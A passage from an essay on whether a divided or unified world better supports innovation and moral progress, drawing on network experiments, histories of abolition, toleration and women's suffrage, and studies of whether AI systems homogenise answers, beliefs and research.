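The best-known real case for Zollman's model has not held up well either, though the model may still be right. Zollman pointed to stomach ulcers, which bacteria usually cause. In the standard account, doctors gave up the bacterial theory after 1954, when gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined more than a thousand people and found no bacteria, because his staining method could not reveal them. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature of the preceding decade and found that researchers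 had already largely abandoned the theory. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, other laboratories could not repeat their results, and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. Radomski and colleagues suspect that other historical examples of harm from too much communication will be hard to find.

### Groups that meet occasionally

An experiment with people gives stronger support to partial separation. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, asked 144 students in Montpellier to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Players combined three ingredients at a time, choosing from six at the start, and a computer scored each remedy. One combination unlocked a new ingredient, A1, and another unlocked B1. Players who worked with A1 could discover A2 and then A3, while those who worked with B1 could discover B2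 and B3. To advance further, a player had to combine A3 with B3.

Each group had six players, who each made 72 attempts. In twelve groups, all six saw one another's remedies after each attempt. In the other twelve, the players worked as three separate pairs for the first 36 attempts. After that, individual players occasionally visited another pair for three attempts and then went back.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
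|---|---|---|
| Discovered A3 | 50% | 92% |
| Discovered B3 | 33% | 67% |
| Discovered both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups scored higher at first, but on average they stopped improving after only 35 attempts. Once players had a refined remedy based on A, trying the crude early remedies based on B seemed like a waste of an attempt. Seven of the partly connected groups discovered both A3 and B3, and all seven went on to combine them. If the two arrangements were equally good, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. Separation did not guarantee variety, since in three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to follow the same path and so had nothing to combine.

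Derex and Boyd designed the task so that progress required joining two lines of development, and their result applies only where real progress also requires this, as it often does. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) gives the example of medieval ships, whose rudders hung on iron hinges borrowed from the doors of castles and cathedrals. It also cites an analysis of 17.9 million scientific papers, in which papers that drew on an unusual combination of earlier work were more likely to have a large influence.

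They ran their own simulation to find out how much separation is best. They divided 600 imaginary people into one, five, ten or sixty equal groups. In each step, a person has a small chance of improving their most complex technique, then copies techniques from other members of the group, and occasionally visits another group. Copying sometimes goes wrong, and more complex techniques are harder to copy correctly. To improve a technique of complexity C, a person must already know at least Cʳ different techniques, so a higher r makes invention depend more on variety.

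| Value of r | Techniques needed to improve one of complexity 5 | Number of groups that did best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 1.3 | about 8 | 5 |
| 1.6 | about 13 | 10 |

When invention did not depend on variety, dividing the population into groups was always harmful. When invention depended on variety, a single group ran out of different techniques to combine, and an intermediate number of groups did best. Sixty groups of ten people did badly in every case, because too few people learned each complex technique to preserve it. Frequent contact between groups also removed the advantage of division. When the chance of visiting another group rose from 1 to 10 per cent per step, the groups became alike and their techniques stayed simpler. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017), by Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, uses a different model, in which better techniques also allow a population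 to grow. In that model, moderate contact was better than either very little or a great deal.

These results resemble Schönholzer and Weese's "sweet spot" for competition between European states, but they don't independently confirm it, because Schönholzer and Weese counted how often cities changed rulers, while the simulation's measure is the number of groups of people who learn from one another. We also can't use the simulation to work out how many groups the real world needs, because nobody has measured r for real technologies.

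Derex and colleagues cautiously suggest that Europe's divisions may have helped it in this way, alongside many other factors. They add that groups can explore different possibilities without living in different places. Specialisation lets them do this without political borders. Physicists and doctors, for example, can read each other's journals but mostly work on different problems, and discoveries about atomic nuclei in the 1940s eventually led to magnetic resonance imaging in medicine.

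Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that merging communities reduces variety. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) found that after the Second World War, players of the board game Go used the widest range of openings when they belonged to many small communities, and a narrower range as they joined fewer and larger ones. This does not mean that play got worse, since players may have dropped some openings after learning that they were weak.

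### When well-connected groups do better

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested the same idea on people and got the opposite result. *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) reports 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 players, each arranged in one of eight networks, searched a map for oil. In each round, players chose a spot and saw its yield, along with the spots and yields of the players they were connected to. The map had several peaks, which should have favoured slow networks, but the networks that spread information fastest did better. Mason and Watts called the result unambiguous.

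Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the task. A player stuck on a low peak of the oil map could try any other spot in the next round, and one lucky guess could reveal a higher peak. In the remedy game, a lucky guess could not help a player who had spent every attempt on path A, because the best remedies on path B required ingredients that nobody had discovered. Most technology is more like the remedy game, since nobody could have guessed their way to a jet engine without the metals and fuels it requires. The oil map is a better model for choices among options that already exist, such as where to build a port.

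The number of peaks also matters. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and see their neighbours' scores. With only one peak, the networks that spread information fastest did best, because every good score led people towards the same answer. When the problem required broader exploration, networks made up of small cliques did better.

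The result also depends on how people decide what to copy. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016), Barkoczi and Galesic simulated ten networks and found that slow networks did better when people copied the most successful person they could see, while fast networks did better when people adopted the most common solution around them. This is probably because a new solution then needs several users before it can spread, which already slows agreement. In *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (2020), data scientists competed to improve statistical models and adopted a new solution only if it beat the one they had. Slow networks did better in all 16 competitions, both on the best solution found and on the average.

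In all these studies people share finished answers, but they can also help one another find new ones. Akçakır and colleagues gave 16 simulated agents different skills, so that each could see possible improvements that others missed. An agent could either copy a neighbour's solution or ask how the neighbour would try to improve the agent's current solution. A fully connected group did better than agents arranged in a line when they mostly asked for advice, but worse when they mostly copied. On hard problems, the best solution found by a group that only copied was worse than the best found by the same agents working alone, although the group's average member did better. Groups could get most of the benefits of both advice and copying by exchanging advice first and copying later.

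This is the most encouraging finding for a unified world, because people could stay in close contact without losing the benefits of variety. But the simulated agents keep their different skills however much they talk, whereas real people who talk constantly may come to see the same possibilities and so have little new advice for each other.

*Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) reports an experiment in which groups of 16 people had to solve a problem by gathering clues and then explaining them. People in tightly clustered networks gathered a wider range of facts but proposed a narrower range of theories. A society might therefore gain by sharing its evidence quickly and giving people time to interpret it separately.

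Borders are only one way to provide that time. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that stubborn individuals, errors in communication and sparse networks all improve a group's final answer by delaying agreement. If so, a world without independent states could still search well, as long as something else stopped everyone from agreeing too early.

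### States, wars and values

In all of these studies, players and agents were free to try any idea they came up with, and nobody could ban a remedy or punish the player who proposed it. The studies therefore test only one effect of Europe's borders, which was to slow copying. They leave out people's ability to leave for another country and the restraint this put on rulers.

The remedy game also leaves out war. A pair that fell behind earned a few euros less and could still learn from its next visitor, whereas a state that fell behind might lose its independence, and with it whatever its people had learned to do differently. The best amount of separation might be very different in an experiment where losing groups disappeared.

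The results are also harder to apply to moral questions, which have no equivalent of the score the computer showed after every attempt. If societies copied whatever made their neighbours rich, partial separation might help them discover a more profitable form of slavery.

The remedy experiment offers some hope for a world under a single authority, because the experimenters were such an authority. They divided the players into pairs, decided when visits happened and could have ended the separation at any time, so the pairs produced useful variety without being independent. But the experimenters did not care which remedy won, and no player could lobby them to suppress a rival's. A world government that tried to keep its provinces partly separate would have its own opinions about their customs, and would constantly hear from people who wanted their neighbours' customs stopped.

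## How moral change has happened across and within states

A moral reform usually passes through several stages, and having separate states may help at one stage and hinder at another. First, people who live comfortably with a practice come to see that it wrongs somebody. Then some society has to show that it can manage without the practice. After that the reform has to spread, and someone has to enforce it against people who still profit from breaking it. The abolition of slavery, religious toleration and votes for women all went through these stages, so their histories can show at which stages separate states helped or hindered reform.

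### Contention, experiments and threats

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has used the history of slavery to work out how societies correct moral errors. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says moral principles are those that everybody could accept together. What other people can accept is partly a question of fact, so a philosopher can't settle it by thought alone. Her example is Nicolas de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery and favoured equal rights for women. He wanted women to have their rights immediately but thought most slaves should wait decades for theirs, to keep the economy from collapsing and slaveholders from losing their fortunes. Anderson attributes the difference to bias.

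Powerful people easily assume that rules which suit them suit everyone. Anderson's remedy is contention, by which she means petitions, boycotts, strikes, escapes and other action that makes it hard for the powerful to carry on as before. She compares it to blinding in drug trials, which doesn't guarantee a true result but gives people more reason to trust it. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious and had captained slave ships without moral scruples. He came to look back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, a summary of one of Anderson's lectures. According to the same summary, social movements can also be reactionary, and can fail.

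Contention exposes a bad rule, but people also need to find a better one. Anderson argues that they can do this through what Mill called "experiments in living", in which societies try different rules and learn whether everyone affected can live with them. Her account requires people who can object and places that follow a different rule, but those places need not be sovereign states.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell (2018), in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, ask instead when people are willing to extend moral concern to outsiders. They compare exclusive morality to the armour that some water fleas grow only when they detect traces of predators in the water. On their theory, people become hostile to outsiders when they grow up amid signs of attack, disease or competition for scarce resources, and more inclusive when those signs are absent. The signs can be false, and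 leaders who gain from fear may spread them. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good" that spreads widely and lasts only in favourable conditions. Their evidence includes experiments in which one player offers a stranger a share of a sum of money, and the stranger can refuse, leaving both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets offered much fairer shares than people from societies without them.

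If this is right, the military rivalry that may have improved Europe's weapons and governments should also have made its people less willing to treat foreigners and minorities as equals. But Gibbard, in an admiring review also titled *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, points out that people can revise their norms in many directions, some bad, and that the theory does not explain why some criticisms convince people and others do not.

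### Abolishing slavery

The history of slavery suggests that having many states is not enough to produce moral discoveries. Slavery had existed in a great many states before the eighteenth century, and slaves had often rebelled. Yet the historian Christopher Brown told the 80,000 Hours podcast that no lasting movement against slavery arose anywhere until the British one of the 1700s. Vermont prohibited the enslavement of adults in 1777, and Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780, but their abolitionists shared a language and religious networks with Britain's, so they hardly count as an independent case.

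The British abolitionist movement grew out of religious variety within one state. According to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999), its core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists. The law made Dissenters marry in Anglican chapels and kept them out of universities and various public offices. They saw the slave owners, the aristocracy and the established Church as a single corrupt system, and many feared that God would punish England for it. In 1791 and 1792 abolitionists sent Parliament petitions with about 390,000 signatures, more than the number of people who had elected it. Foreign activists made almost no difference to the movement's success, and its connections with France harmed it.

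The loss of the American colonies in 1783 mattered more, because many Britons took it as a sign of God's anger. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown also traces the movement to the political and moral climate that the American Revolution created.

War with France then delayed reform. Bills to abolish the slave trade passed the House of Commons in 1792 and 1793 but stalled in the House of Lords. The French Revolution and the war made conservatives afraid of any reform, and Kaufmann and Pape count six narrow defeats in the Commons between 1795 and 1805. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, during the war but after victory at Trafalgar had made Britain safer. This timing fits Buchanan and Powell's theory well. Rivalry also gave the cause some help, because after Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, abolition let Britons feel morally superior to the French.

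In the United States, enslaved people could answer their owners' defense of slavery by escaping to the free states. Slaveholders wrote at length that slaves were happier than northern wage workers. Anderson replies that slaves kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south to become slaves. But the border protected fugitives only to the extent that the North could refuse to return them. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required northern officials to help owners recover them, and Canada, under British rule, became the safer refuge. In 1851, abolitionists in Syracuse, New York, broke the law to free a captured man, William Henry, from a courthouse.

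Americans also watched the results when Britain began freeing some 800,000 enslaved people, most of them in the Caribbean, in 1834. The minister who introduced the measure called it a "mighty experiment". The *Introduction* to a book on the American reaction (Gabriel 2023) describes more than thirty years of argument over the results. Abolitionists sent envoys to the islands to find out whether former slaves worked productively for wages, and whether their education, religion and morals had improved. Opponents reported ruin and disorder, and warned that emancipation would bring the same to the United States.

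Abolition had poor economic results in the British Caribbean. Sugar output there fell by nearly 25 per cent in the 35 years after the slave trade ended, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. But growing more sugar was not freed people's goal. They went on strike, left the plantations and resisted missionaries who tried to control how they lived and worshipped. Anderson (2014) argues in *The Quest for Free Labor* that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have given them. Although the British experiment did not show that free workers were cheaper, it showed that a colony could end slavery without the general disorder slaveholders had predicted.

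Britain also tried to end other countries' slave trades, but the division of the world into sovereign states mainly hindered this effort. Merchants from other countries took over the business that Britain had given up. International law protected merchant ships, so a slave trader could usually escape the Royal Navy by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches, often the United States. An average of 525,000 enslaved people per decade crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

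| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal effort | 0.05% |

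These items add up to 1.95 per cent, slightly more than the published total, so the estimate is rough, but the ships, diplomats and courts clearly cost very little. About three-quarters of the loss came from trade that British businesses gave up or lost, and most of the rest came from higher sugar prices, compensation to slave owners and lost customs revenue. Part of the loss occurred because Britain's rivals kept buying slaves. If every country had stopped at once, planters in Cuba and Brazil could not have undercut planters in Jamaica by importing new slaves.

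Scholars disagree about how much of the success in ending the slave trade was due to force. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, argues that treaties, enforced by international and national courts, were central. Kaufmann and Pape stress that the treaties achieved little until Britain backed them with warships. In 1850 the British navy entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil gave way within months. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade.

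Britain kept up its patrols against the slave trade for reasons of both conscience and party politics. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports research by Gwee and Tan, who found that principled opposition to the trade best explained parliamentary support for the patrols. Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate after 1832, more than the gap between the two main parties, so both parties needed their votes.

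A world government could have ended the Atlantic slave trade sooner once it wanted to, but it probably would not have wanted to in the 1790s. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, so Britain, the power best able to enforce abolition, had only recently been the largest slave trader.

### Religious toleration

Religious minorities in Europe often survived by crossing a border. When Louis XIV withdrew the legal protection of France's Protestants in 1685, perhaps 200,000 of them left, and within weeks the ruler of Brandenburg invited them to settle there. Refuge also helped people develop the case for toleration. John Locke wrote his *Letter Concerning Toleration* in exile in the Dutch Republic. Some English visitors concluded from the Republic's prosperity that a country with several religions could be peaceful and rich.

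But refuge could also make intolerance easier to maintain. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories, and allowed subjects who disagreed to leave. This spared lives, but it sorted people by religion, and a prince whose dissenters had left did not have to learn to live with them. Not every host believed in toleration as a principle, either. The Calvinist ruler of Brandenburg invited French refugees who shared his faith.

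In *Persecution and Toleration* (2019), the economists Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama give stronger states most of the credit for religious toleration. They argue that medieval rulers lacked the officials to tax and judge everyone individually, so they governed people as members of religious groups and relied on the clergy to make their rule seem legitimate. A king might protect Jews because he could tax their moneylending, then stop when he found a better bargain. Edward I expelled them from England in 1290, and Parliament granted him a large tax. Once states had enough tax collectors and courts of their own, they could apply the same rules to everyone and needed the Church less.

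In an earlier study with a colleague, Johnson and Koyama examined 1,366 persecutions of Jews in 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. In a typical five-year period, a Jewish community faced about a 2 per cent chance of persecution. Colder growing seasons, which hurt harvests, raised that chance by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and the effect was larger in weak states. We would expect something similar from Buchanan and Powell's theory, in which people turn on outsiders in hard times unless a government can stop them.

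Strong governments could also persecute more thoroughly. Louis XIV persecuted Protestants while ruling one of the most powerful states in Europe, and Spain expelled about 300,000 people of Muslim descent between 1609 and 1614. Johnson and Koyama's theory allows for such cases because it holds that toleration also requires rulers to stop depending on religion for their authority, but this means that state strength alone explains less. Strong states also did not always grant toleration willingly. Britain opened most public offices to Dissenters in 1828 and to Catholics in 1829, and Kaufmann and Pape attribute these reforms to popular pressure and the danger of uprisings in Ireland.

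### Votes for women

Women's suffrage spread from small places. The legislature of Wyoming Territory gave women the vote in 1869, partly to attract settlers. In 1893 Wyoming's state legislature declared that women's voting had done great good and no harm, and sent the declaration to other legislatures. That year New Zealand became the first self-governing country to let women vote in national elections. Opponents had predicted broken homes and neglected children, but suffragists could now point to places where women voted and families carried on as before.

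These places did not come to the idea of women's suffrage independently. Many of New Zealand's campaigners belonged to the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, which an American missionary had brought there in 1885. States were also slow to follow one another's example. By 1896 Colorado, Utah and Idaho had joined Wyoming, but no other American state followed until 1910. The Nineteenth Amendment bound the states that still refused in 1920, though southern states kept most Black women from voting until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

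Switzerland shows how long a self-governing community can ignore its neighbours' example. German and Austrian women gained the vote in 1918, but Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971. In a 1959 referendum, two-thirds of the men who voted rejected women's suffrage. On the same day, men in the canton of Vaud approved it for cantonal elections, so local autonomy let some cantons start early and others hold out. The men of Appenzell Innerrhoden refused again in 1990, and women there gained the cantonal vote only because the federal supreme court imposed it later that year.

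For half a century, Swiss men could see that women's suffrage worked in neighbouring Germany. This example had little effect because the women harmed by their exclusion had no vote on ending it. They could have moved to Germany, but few people would leave their home and family to gain the vote, so emigration put hardly any pressure on Swiss men.

### What division and unity contributed

The table shows where each stage mainly took place.

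| | Slavery | Religious toleration | Women's suffrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering the claim | Enslaved people, and religious minorities in Britain and America | Minorities and exiles in several countries | Movements in close contact across several countries |
| Showing it workable | Northern US states, British Caribbean | Dutch Republic | Wyoming, New Zealand |
| Spreading it | British pressure, the American Civil War | Migration and imitation | Imitation and national campaigns |
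| Enforcing it | Royal Navy, US government | Stronger states | US Constitution, Swiss supreme court |

Separate jurisdictions contributed most by showing that a reform could work. But few of these places were fully sovereign. Wyoming was a territory under Congress, New Zealand was a British colony, and Parliament in London had ordered the trial of free labour in Jamaica. The power to make different local laws was enough to test a reform, but a central government could take that power away. Utah gave women the vote in 1870, and Congress took it from them in 1887 in a law against polygamy among the territory's Mormons. Many supporters of that law believed they were correcting a wrong done to women.

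Moral discovery depended more on whether minorities could meet, publish and petition where they lived than on borders. Borders became important when a government did not allow these activities, as in Locke's case. Reforms then spread best where places with different laws were in close contact, though they often stalled when they relied on imitation alone.

Unity helped enforcement most, and some improvements in behaviour may need little besides enforcement. In *Moral progress*, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) report Buchanan and Powell's suggestion that violence in Europe declined after about 1450 largely because states became better at keeping the peace, rather than because people's motives changed.

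But a strong authority enforces whatever it believes at the time. The United States government made northerners return escaped slaves in 1850 and made southerners free their slaves fifteen years later. Unity is therefore most useful late in a reform, after people have discovered the moral claim and tried it in practice. Earlier unity can entrench the error, and nobody can reliably tell at the time which stage a moral question has reached.

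### Judging whether a change is progress

It is harder to tell whether a moral reform has worked than whether a pump has, since a pump can be judged by how much water it raises. Americans looking at the same Caribbean islands disagreed for thirty years about whether emancipation had succeeded, partly because they disagreed about its purpose. Sugar output suggested that it had failed, but freed people did not want to go back to slavery, and by that measure it had obviously succeeded.

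Sauer and colleagues describe several standards that philosophers have proposed, including total happiness, the range of beings people care about, and a list of ten capabilities that every government should secure for its citizens. Many writers avoid choosing a standard and instead ask how changes that most people now approve of came about. Critics object that this takes present-day values for granted. Clarke (2019) makes a similar complaint in *The Space Between* about the "liberal presuppositions" in Buchanan and Powell's theory. Abolition, toleration and women's suffrage are also chosen with hindsight, so studying them reveals little about reforms that failed or that later generations regretted.

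Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, suggests judging a moral change by the process that produced it instead of by its result. If people changed a norm because they had corrected a bias or learned from an experiment in living, we have a reason to think the change was an improvement. This test doesn't assume in advance which norms are better, and it fits the idea of moral progress as error correction. But people still have to decide whose objections count. The 1959 Swiss referendum on women's suffrage was an orderly vote after a long public debate, but women could not vote in it.

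Another possible test is agreement. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that values in many countries have recently moved in the same liberal direction because people are losing their biases and getting closer to the moral truth. According to Sauer and colleagues, his critics reply that liberal values attract people by offering safety and tend to make societies richer, which would explain why these values spread whether or not they are true.

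Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that past moral progress gives much reason to expect future agreement on what is good. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they point out that modern people learned their values from modern society, so we should expect them to prefer those values to older ones. They also suggest explanations for the recent convergence under which it need not continue. Liberal values may have won partly by luck, and might have lost if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union the Cold War. Liberal values may also have spread because they help industrial societies prosper, in which case the trend could end once human labour has no economic value. Or countries may be conforming to one another to make trade easier and war less likely.

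Outward conformity can eventually change what people sincerely believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Mormon polygamy, which the church's president renounced after a revelation in 1890, when the church was under intense pressure from the federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They also mention the many countries that abolished slavery under British pressure. Abolition was right, but if a hundred countries agree because one power pressed them to, their agreement is much weaker evidence that a view is correct than if they had each reached it separately. If that power had been wrong, they would all have made the same error.

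Existing agreement may also be shallow. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter will both want to cure diseases, but if they had enough power to redesign human lives, they would want very different lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people tend to overlook moral decline. Factory farms, which did not exist in 1900, now slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

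Moorhouse and MacAskill's last reason is a particular problem for Anderson's account. Slaves, religious minorities and women could speak up for themselves, but chickens cannot organise or strike, people who do not yet exist cannot complain, and developers could design digital minds that never object to servitude. Researchers can test which of two cages a hen prefers, but she cannot campaign for better laws or flee to a country that has them. More countries or more freedom to protest would not by themselves bring her interests to anyone's attention.

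## Whether today's AI systems narrow variation

Many people now get answers from the same few AI systems, so researchers can start to observe whether this makes people and their work more alike. No AI system yet settles disputes between countries, so the available evidence is about chatbots, research tools and groups of AI programs that work together.

### Similar answers from different models

Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. If rival companies' models gave very different answers, someone who distrusted one could ask another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how much answers differ between models. They collected about 26,000 real requests with no single right answer, then put 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each.

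They compared the answers with software that turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar wording and meaning get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Those from DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and GPT-4o, an American one, averaged 0.81, and the two models' advertisements for a phone case shared several phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the developers may have used the same data or trained their models on other models' output, but the researchers could not check this because companies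 keep their training methods secret.

These scores look less extreme next to a fairer baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their score even if their ideas differ, so the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues noted for answers to unrelated requests is too low a baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, picked out pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72.

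| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in the original study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by their embeddings | 61% | 32% |

The original effect shrinks but does not disappear, since pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Counting the ideas directly also reveals a lot of repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and got a river in 80.5 per cent of 750 answers. They summarised the variety as an effective number of metaphors,

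exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of metaphor i. If k metaphors are equally common, this equals k. For the 617 answers that offered only one metaphor, it was 1.86, so 15 models from three companies produced less variety than two equally popular metaphors would. Time was an unusually repetitive subject, though. It was among the least varied of the twelve they tried.

People might be just as repetitive. The comparison of time to a river is at least as old as the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, and neither team measured how varied human answers are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid online participants but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

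Users can get some variety back by asking for it. When the request told the model to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of classifiable answers, but the number of different ideas did not reliably rise. Users who have never seen the less common answers also have little reason to ask for them.

### Whether people's own ideas narrow

Repetitive answers would matter more if they changed what people think, and if developers then trained new models on what those people wrote. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how this loop could entrench a false belief. In its model, a group of people and one AI adviser estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every person collects new evidence and hears the adviser's estimate, which the adviser bases on everyone's estimates. People treat the adviser as an independent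 source, so they count their own earlier opinions twice.

Suppose the adviser gives each person's estimate a weight λ₁, and each person gives the adviser's estimate a weight λ₂. When confidence passes from the people to the adviser and back, it is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the result is 0.25, so recycled confidence fades and the group settles on the true value. With weights of 0.2, the result is 4, so recycled confidence quadruples on each round trip, while new evidence adds only a fixed amount per round. Early errors soon outweigh anything people learn later, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never settles on the true value.

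More users do not guarantee this outcome. An adviser with a million users would presumably give each of them very little weight. If that weight were 1/(N − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if people trusted the adviser more than themselves. An adviser with its own evidence about the world would also weaken the loop.

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in people's own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using the cheaper GPT-3.5. However, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model.

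A stricter test followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences between them. All six measures of variety pointed to a loss after the updates, but only two were statistically significant. People may also have changed what they used the chatbot for, and what someone types into a chatbot is a poor record of what they believe. The data are consistent with the hypothesis but fall far short of showing that beliefs have locked in.

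### Scientists who use AI

Research papers show what people choose to work on better than chat messages do. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified 310,957 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

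As a group, though, their papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a 768-dimensional space according to its subject, then measured how wide a region a batch of papers covered. The region was 4.63 per cent narrower for papers using AI than for other papers. Later papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less than usual. Researchers in a new field normally build on each other's work, but here many built on one well-known result and took little notice of each other's work.

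The narrowing apparently happens because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists who use it to the same well-documented subjects. Neither funding nor the earlier popularity of a subject explained the pattern. The papers in the study used many separate AI methods, most of them older than chatbots, so the study is better evidence that a shared incentive can narrow research than that advice from a few similar AI systems can.

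Papers using AI made up less than 1 per cent of the total, so we also can't conclude that science as a whole has shrunk by 4.63 per cent. These papers would narrow the rest of science only if they drew scientists away from other subjects. The career rewards make this plausible, but Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

A newer study of individual papers is more favourable to AI. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, scored more than a million papers for creativity, defined as being both new and useful to other scientists. Papers using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Those that applied existing AI tools did best at combining earlier work in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem introduced more new terms.

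Ding and colleagues use citations to measure usefulness, so part of the advantage may reflect how fashionable AI is. Their result is also compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found. If a thousand chemists each applied a new technique to the same large database in a way nobody had tried, every paper would count as creative even though they were all about the same few molecules.

### A mediator that looks for agreement

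An order kept by AI would need systems that can handle disagreement. The best-known experiment with such a system is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how free and equal discussion could lead people to agree.

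Members of small groups in Britain each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for each group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then picked the draft that would win a vote if those predictions were right. Members criticised that draft, and the system revised it in response.

More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups ended up less divided than they began. Successful statements kept to the majority's position but included points that dissenters had made.

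Minorities therefore had more influence on the wording than they would have had in a simple vote. But a statement can acknowledge a minority's concern and still reduce the number of people who hold the minority's view. The questions had no known answers, so the experiment could not show whether people had moved towards a better opinion or only a more common one. Since one system wrote for every group, any slant it had could have moved every group in the same direction.

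Several of the same researchers later trained language models to stand in for individual people in a similar search for consensus, and concluded that this was feasible (Jarrett et al., *Language agents as digital representatives in collective decision-making*, 2025). If such stand-ins were widely used, debate could reflect a narrower range of opinion than the public holds, unless the models differed from one another as much as the people do.

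### One agent for everyone, or one each

One shared AI system can divide a scarce resource better than many separate ones can. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving a whole group with a team of agents, one for each person. An agent here is a language model that can use software to carry out tasks. Across 77 scenarios, people had competing requests for a shared resource, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget.

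The table gives results for the model Claude Opus 5. The first two rows are percentages of the best possible result, and the third is the percentage of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

| | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | One per person, after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
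| Software changes before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Urgent appointments | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Large teams did badly partly because many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 per cent of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In other tasks, agents overrode one another's choices or placed an order before reading the messages about it.

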